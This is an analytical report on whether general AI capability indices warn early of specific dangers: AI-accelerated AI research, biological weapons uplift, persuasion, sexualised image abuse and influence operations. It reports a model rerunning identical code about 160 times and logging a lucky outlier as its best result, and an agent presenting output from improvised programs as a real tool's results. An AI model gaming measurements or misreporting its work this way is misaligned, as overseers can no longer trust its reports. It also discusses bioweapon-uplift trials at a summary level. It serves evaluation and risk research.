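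Anthropic also points out that the slope reflects the past. Only earlier models could have sped up work on Mythos Preview, so the bend does not show what Mythos Preview itself could do for later research. That is correct, but it does not rule out AI as the cause of the bend. If weaker models had already doubled the pace of progress, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have started earlier than Anthropic thought.

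The argument about productivity concerns the cause more directly. Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company argues that this does not make AI progress four times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. For example, if a project needs three weeks of staff work followed by six weeks of experiments, doing the staff work four times faster cuts the total from nine weeks to 6.75, which is only a 1.33-fold speedup.

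Economists express this relationship as an elasticity, written here as ε:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

Anthropic estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about fortyfold. If ε is constant, 40^ε = 2 gives an ε of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. With an ε of 0.5, the same gain would double progress and cross the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ε, which is hard to measure.

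The fourfold figure is also doubtful, though any error probably favours Anthropic's conclusion, since METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains. Output figures are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that major research contributions initially attributed to Mythos Preview turned out to be smaller when the company checked them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. However, Anthropic mainly checked claims that the model had done something impressive. Such checks can correct exaggerated claims but are unlikely to find contributions that nobody noticed.

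Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, rather than on any of these reasons. The model did not seem close to replacing the staff. In one session, it ran about 160 further experiments after it had finished optimising some code, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result. Such examples are good evidence that the model could not fully replace staff, but weaker evidence that it could not greatly speed up their work if they caught its mistakes.

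Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffold. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but didn't think the report's evidence was enough to show this. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and recommended reporting more leading indicators.

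### Later models and more direct measures

Mythos 5, released in June, was the first test of whether the bend would continue. If AI had started a compounding acceleration, each new model should have been further above the old trend than the last. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, but both were about the same distance above the old trend. Anthropic concluded that capabilities had jumped once and then continued to grow at the old rate. The Mythos 5.1 results in September supported this conclusion.

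The evidence against a doubling is only moderate. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's index with about a month of progress. At that rate, the index should have risen about 4 points in the twelve weeks between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 if the old trend had continued, or about 8 if the pace had doubled. It rose 2.5 points, from 159.5 to 162.0 on the recalculated scale. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 extends to 169, so the measurement alone does not exclude an 8-point gain.

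A second jump may have followed in November. On Epoch AI's public index, after allowing for revisions, Claude Fable 5.2 was about seven points ahead of Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. That is roughly twice the monthly rate Mowshowitz gives, although the two indexes use different benchmarks. As with Mythos Preview, one model is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because it saw early signs of acceleration and its task suite had become saturated.

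The August report also introduced CoBench, a more direct test of whether a model could do the work of Anthropic's staff. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so it uses a lower score to rule out that ability. But CoBench mostly tests diagnosis, and a model that scores below 85% could still speed up research in other ways.

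Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on CoBench, while an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On the general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. An analyst with only the index would have expected about a month's progress and missed a large gain in a skill that Anthropic uses in its own research. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, higher than Mythos 5, although it was lower on the index. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company planned to keep Model 2 internal, so the public would not have seen its results on any outside benchmark.

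METR found a similar difference when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend increase in specific AI research skills. Anthropic's index showed no further acceleration for that model. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks, in which case the result would overstate their usefulness in other research. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

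### Which measure moved first

On the research tasks, Opus 4.5 passed the 8-hour threshold for the code task in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed the 40-hour threshold with the experimental scaffold in February 2026. The index bent upwards only later, with Mythos Preview in April. But the task results came too early to be of much use as a warning, since Anthropic still judged in September that neither condition for its threshold had been met.

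The index can detect the feedback loop only after a delay, because a model has to help researchers build a better model, which evaluators then have to test. Mythos 5 came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Evaluators need at least one more model to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. CoBench can detect a relevant skill before that skill has affected any later model, as it did with Model 2. Anthropic's internal measures of research speed could also give earlier warning, but the company says that they too lag and might miss a very recent acceleration.

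An advantage of the index is that outsiders can calculate a slope ratio from public benchmark scores. CoBench requires Anthropic's private code and messages, and the company removed many of its other indicators of acceleration from the public version of its August report.

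## Biological and chemical weapons, where the specific alarm rang first

Results in biology led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards eleven months before its general index bent upwards in April 2026. The company announced the change on 22 May 2025 along with Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent on 17 July. General time horizons were still under two hours, even on METR's highest estimate for o3, the leading model on that measure at the time.

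### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents Opus 4 as the first model the company deployed with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls make the model's weights harder to steal. The company's policy requires ASL-3 if a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said it did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

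The main evidence came from a planning trial that Anthropic describes in the system card for Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out the danger. The groups were so small that chance could have kept the ratio below 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

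Other biology tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it carried out as an agent, and Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as evidence of danger. So factual knowledge alone did not cause the alarm.

Opus 4's general skills gave a less clear signal. Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems, less than the required half. On a data-cleaning task from METR, it succeeded in 15 of 46 runs (33%), above the 20% at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the skill. An alarm based on general skills might therefore have followed soon, but it would have required only better protection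 of the model's weights, which doesn't stop ordinary users from asking about biology.

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3 and can browse the web and run code. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the classification as a precaution because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked important alone. The agent was about as good at hacking as o3, so it stayed below "High" in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI also classed GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" in biology as a precaution.

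Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that by then, agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour.

No single warning level on the time horizon would have suited both biology and hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first "High" launch in cybersecurity, had a horizon of about 6.5 hours in February 2026. A warning set at 75 minutes would have gone off with o3 in April 2025, shortly before the biology decisions but ten months early for hacking. A warning set at six hours would have suited hacking, but METR published no result that high until seven months after OpenAI's biology decision.

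The companies had much less evidence about chemical weapons. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and uses the results as an indicator of both dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. For Mythos Preview it asked two experts in chemical weapons defence to probe the model, and their findings resembled those of the biologists. Using biology scores to warn of chemical weapons assumes that the two abilities rise together, just as using a general score assumes that dangerous abilities rise with general ones. The impressions of two experts are only a weak test of whether biological and chemical abilities do so.

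### Why advice needs little autonomy

In the danger that most concerned both companies, a person obtains materials, carries out experiments and keeps going when they fail, while the model supplies advice that would otherwise require years of training. The model may need only a minute for each answer, so its ability to work alone for hours matters little. METR's 2024 protocol listed this kind of help among the harms it would miss.

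The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in 2025, measures such advice more directly. Its questions cover practical virology, including why experiments go wrong. In the version Anthropic uses, each question has text, an image and several statements, and a model must select all the correct statements and no others. If a question had five statements, random guessing would succeed once in 32 attempts. Experts averaged 22.1%. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

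Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was just under METR's one-hour threshold, had already beaten the expert average. OpenAI uses a version of 350 of SecureBio's virology questions on which people average 40%. Even GPT-4o scored higher than that, and it was released in May 2024, almost a year before METR measured any model above one hour. This comparison is based on when models had the ability, not on when a warning about it was published.

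Models passed the test so early that it soon stopped being useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts, but Anthropic had decided that the model did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 also passed, so passing could not explain why it needed stronger protection than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic called the test saturated.

General agentic skill did make some difference in 2025. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent also failed them. But it correctly answered four of ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Searching and combining sources is a general skill, and SecureBio thought it would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

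Seven experts OpenAI invited to test the agent rated its advice as close to a specialist's, but found it weaker at carrying out tasks itself. They also found wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. Inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and the judgement to notice such mistakes.

### Novices in the laboratory

A high score on virology questions matters less if people cannot turn the answers into laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do that work, in the largest public trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Active Site randomly assigned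 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

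The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher completion rates than the internet group at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and more of them might have finished in a longer trial.

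Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift and one with ten that found a trend in favour of AI.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems with models that included o3 and Opus 4. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline result, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, is based on a ratio of odds.

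| Trial | Participants | Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Up to two days of written planning | 63% of marks | 25% of marks |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours for the longest | just over 17% correct | about 5% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |

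The novices in the computer trial averaged 5.1% on the VCT without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than SecureBio's experts scored. In the laboratory, a different group with similar models was no more likely to finish than people who had only the internet. A novice's VCT score with AI is therefore a poor guide to what that novice can do in a laboratory.

This may be partly because SecureBio's questions are written in experts' language, while novices often do not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image. More training in using AI might have helped, although the people who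 used it most did no better at growing cells.

These results weaken the case that the 2025 models were seriously dangerous when used by novices. Even the upper end of the laboratory estimate, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial. The comparison is loose, because the two trials measured different work and Anthropic's policy covers people with a science degree, who may persist for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case, since the same models could be more helpful with better tools and more experienced users.

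The laboratory evidence also came too late to guide the decisions. Active Site published its results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial of each model will get results for models it has already replaced. The planning trial was a weaker proxy for harm, but Anthropic could run it before release.

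A large effect in the laboratory might raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs intent, materials and money, whereas the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory.

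*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It cites newer work in which leading models gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that novices faced in 2025, but they would still have to carry out the procedure by hand.

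### Uneven progress in Mythos Preview

Between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the longest general time horizon grew from under two hours to 16 hours or more. If biological danger had closely followed general skill, all the biology tests should have shown large gains. Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview were much less uniform.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Result Anthropic would consider notable |
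|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.221 or more |
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 | above 0.80 |
| Critical failures in a written protocol, out of 18 (lower is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 | below 1.8 |

The last row comes from a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology task. Those who used Mythos Preview did better than those who used Opus 4.6, and significantly better than those with only the internet. But no one wrote a complete protocol, and the average number of critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure, was more than twice the level Anthropic would have considered notable.

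In an earlier round of this trial, participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, even though the newer model had a time horizon more than twice as long. Each group had only ten people, so the difference may be noise, and the Opus 4.5 group could also spread its work over four days instead of three. Still, the results showed no sign of the newer model's large gain in general skill.

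Mythos Preview also scored lower than both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test related to DNA order screening. Like Opus 4.6, it could meet some of the requirements but could not reliably meet them all at once. An evaluator who saw only the general index would have expected an improvement.

In the scenario trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological event, and outside experts graded the plans. They judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed, and even the best had technical gaps. They thought the results were consistent with those of earlier models. In several cases the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

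More than a dozen specialists who tested the model directly found similar weaknesses. They rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which meant information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised its ability to combine findings from different fields, which compressed weeks of reading into one session. They criticised it for producing overcomplicated plans and stating guesses as confidently as established facts.

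Poor judgement also held models back in Epoch AI's tests of office work and METR's tests of research. A general measure that included judgement might therefore predict these biology results better than a time horizon based on tasks with clear answers. Researchers would still need to check it against biology tests, because a model with good judgement about software could have poor judgement about experiments.

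Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it kept strong filters and access controls. It judged that the model did not reach the higher threshold, for novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The model's ability to summarise published research matters mainly for known weapons, while its weak scientific judgement is a larger obstacle to creating new ones. A single biology score would have hidden this difference, and a general score is even less informative about it.

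### Design models and the agents that run them

Besides language models, biologists use specialised AI models trained on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of molecules, and other models propose new proteins. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) notes that scientists have used such models to discover antibiotics, speed up vaccine development and design enzymes. The same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

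General agent scores do not measure the risk from biological design models. A model that predicts protein structures cannot browse the web or fix software, so it would have no meaningful time horizon on METR's tasks. A much better design model could make an expert more dangerous without changing any general agent's score.

The best reply is that most people need help to use such models, and agents can increasingly provide it. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent could not install or run a biological design tool that SecureBio asked it to use, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Installing unfamiliar software and recovering from errors are general agentic skills. As agents get better at them, people who can't operate a design tool may be able to have an agent do it for them.

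By 2026 agents were doing well on several biological tasks that require software skills. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight models on designing DNA fragments, on a task related to order screening, and on writing code for a laboratory robot. Every model outperformed the median human expert on all three. The experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the tasks, partly because of programming mistakes, while some models achieved perfect scores on fragment design or the robot task. The experts were qualified, but they earned $200 per task for up to five hours' work, which may not have been enough to get their best effort.

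ABC-Bench supports the view that general programming skill contributes to biological ability, but it does not show that the time horizon gives early warning. Experts spent about five hours on each task, and the models tested included Opus 4, from a time when no model had a two-hour horizon. Models could therefore beat experts on these tasks well before their general horizons reached five hours. Models were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method. This suggests that their main difficulty was finding a new approach, which a measure of task length may not capture.

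Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave instructions, photographs of the equipment and any error messages to OpenAI's o4-mini-high, then ran the model's code on the robot. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. Robots could therefore replace some of the manual skill that novices lacked in Active Site's trial. However, someone would still have to obtain the equipment and materials, and the experiments covered only one step of a longer process.

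A test of Mythos Preview gave more direct evidence that a general agent can do design work. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished measurements of how well various genetic sequences performed a function. The model had to write software to predict the performance of other sequences, then propose better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of human results on both prediction and design, though below the best person's. It did moderately better than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5 was notably worse than both. Unlike in the protocol trial, the models ranked in the same order on this task as they did in general skill.

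Anthropic described the task as a necessary but insufficient early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. The task took people at most two to three hours, and Anthropic said its implications for longer work were unclear. The scenario trial is a reason for caution, because the model that designed good sequences from clear data could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones.

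What agents do with biological tools also depends on whether they refuse requests. On ABC-Bench's screening task, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused every request, even though Liu and colleagues had worded the task to hide its purpose. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, refused few or none. The safeguards companies introduced in 2025 therefore cover only part of the danger, and a general skill score does not show which models will refuse.

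Researchers have only begun to measure how much design tools add to an agent's abilities. ABLE scores agents separately on each stage of a protein design project that uses specialised models. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests either measured knowledge or confined the tools to minor parts of the task, and so missed how far the tools amplify an agent. Evaluators could separate the agent's contribution from the tool's by giving agents of different general ability the same design tool, then giving one agent successively better tools. General scores could provide early warning of gains from better agents, but detecting gains from better tools would require testing the tools themselves.

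## Persuasion and faked images, where harm needs little autonomy

Political persuasion happens in the conversation itself, and a faked photograph can do damage as soon as someone posts it. By contrast, someone who gets biological advice from a chatbot still has weeks of laboratory work to do before they can do harm. METR had already named persuasion and faked images among the harms that its general tests could miss. Covert propaganda and fraud are less clear cases, because an agent that could run hundreds of fake accounts unaided might greatly increase their scale.

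### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate the causes of AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement afterward was 10 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

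| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of many replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the best of many replies, leading closed models | 0.63 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
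| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Across the whole range of models, the shift in opinion grew by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so ten thousand times more compute would add about 6 points. But among models that companies had refined with their own post-training (training after the initial training on text), the estimated gain was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger.

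The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so post-training must account for most of the 3.5-point difference between them. Gaining that much from size alone would take about 160 times more training compute. OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. The update may also have improved the model's general ability, in which case a broad capability index might have captured part of the change. The comparison therefore shows that size is a poor guide to persuasiveness among leading models, but it does not show that general ability is a poor guide too.

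The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a program sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. This is a cleaner test because the chatbot itself did not change, so a general indicator would have stayed the same while persuasiveness rose by half. Anyone with a modest budget and enough recorded conversations could do something similar.

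Prompts also had a large effect. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, never added more than 1 point. The most persuasive combinations tended to make the most checkable claims, and these claims were often less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

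Training and prompting therefore explain more of the differences in persuasiveness between leading models than size does. A general index might show that new models will be more persuasive than those from several years earlier, but it would help little in deciding which current model to worry about.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising company by 5.9 points.

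The models' advantage seems to have come from writing speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Chatbots could write this quickly long before they could complete hours of work alone.

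Persuasiveness also grew less than the time horizon did. In the first two of these experiments, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, about 2 more than GPT-4o's March 2025 version had in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed. The newer models were also all prompted to use facts, which could account for the 2-point difference. Meanwhile, the longest time horizon rose from under two hours to almost five by the end of 2025.

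One result does favour a general measure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive of the six models, and it also had a much longer time horizon than GPT-5.4, one of the others. But we cannot tell from one model whether its general skill or some other feature of Anthropic's training made it more persuasive.

A test of attitudes may not even predict other kinds of persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own donation experiment, Opus 4.6 used concrete facts about what a gift would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the model gave about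 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who talked about policy for a median of 14 minutes, and perhaps few voters would choose to do that with a stranger's chatbot.

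### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belong to the same corporate group. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated both companies and gives a chronology in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

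The regulator took no position on the exact number of images but cited outside estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 11,000 an hour, and that more than 23,000 of the images were of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million over about the same period. The companies' own figures don't establish the total. X had removed 126 posts by early March after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count such images from its standalone service.

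| Date | Change to Grok |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Users can generate images within X |
| March–April 2025 | The public @Grok account starts to generate and then edit images in reply to posts |
| July 2025 | A new image model preserves people's faces better when it edits photographs |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other users' pictures |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised edits of real people through @Grok and limits the account's image generation to paying users |

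The changes before January improved the images or made them easier to request and share. None of them required Grok to work for longer, plan or recover from errors, since a user could get a picture from a single request. The main technical ingredients were in place by July, about five months before the wave of abuse. Measures of general skill kept rising over those months, but that would have been no reason to expect this harm in December.

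It is unclear how much the button contributed to the problem. It sent users to Grok's separate website, while the regulator found that the problem arose mainly through the @Grok account. That account's replies were public by default, so other users could see what it had made and ask for the same thing.

The companies had also underestimated the risk. In its privacy assessment, xAI considered malicious users but not the possibility that many people would make sexualised images, and it rated the risk of people occasionally making such images as "low". It did not assess @Grok separately because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing features. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok as a risk.

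The change in Grok's images after xAI's first restrictions is evidence that safeguards and access mattered more than ability. The non-profit AI Forensics examined over 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January, and more than half contained people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, after the restrictions, the share in its sample was close to 10%. Not every such image is abusive. The image generator remained in service, so the fall is unlikely to be due to a loss of ability, though public outrage may have deterred some users. In June the regulator still considered the complaint unresolved, because the companies had not shown that their newer safeguards worked.

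### Influence operations and fraud

Autonomy could matter more in covert propaganda, where operators may have to keep many accounts active, answer people and avoid detection for months. But in the best-documented recent cases, people used a chatbot for parts of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI described two of these cases, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

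The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

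The Iranian operation relied more on volume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to draw little attention.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on its scale for such campaigns, the first it had disrupted at that level. The more successful operation thus depended heavily on unwitting employees, while the mass commenting, which would be easiest to automate, achieved little. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. Operators who report to a superior also have a reason to exaggerate their success.

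Other cases suggest that reaching an audience is harder than producing text. In August, OpenAI described another Russian campaign that had an elaborate website of copied academic work but seemed to have reached relatively few people. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that AI increases the volume of propaganda but does not solve the problem of distributing it. In an invented example, a chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 13 points produces a total change of 13,000 points, while a forged document that moves a million readers by a tenth of a point produces 100,000.

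Agents might eventually help with distribution by opening accounts, passing identity checks and maintaining a false persona. These are general agentic skills, similar to those in METR's argument about rogue replication, so a time horizon could give useful warning of autonomous propaganda networks. It would give less warning of mass persuasion by chat, which consists of many short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

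In fraud, too, mass scam messages need little autonomy, but a romance scam may require weeks of consistent conversation and changes of plan when the victim becomes suspicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams among its case studies. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud was well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity were limited. Without such data, nobody can check whether fraud has grown as agents' time horizons have lengthened.

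### Measures that would have warned

Randomised trials in which people talk with models would give the most direct warning about persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design to compare four companies' models on the minimum wage and immigration, with and without a prompt to use information. The EU treats harmful manipulation as a separate systemic risk, and such a trial would test for it. Developers would have to repeat the trial after each major post-training update to catch changes like the one in GPT-4o.

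Between trials, evaluators might get a cheaper early signal by having models argue with simulated voters and using software to count the models' checkable claims. In the 2026 experiments, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. However, the count might not predict effects on behaviour.

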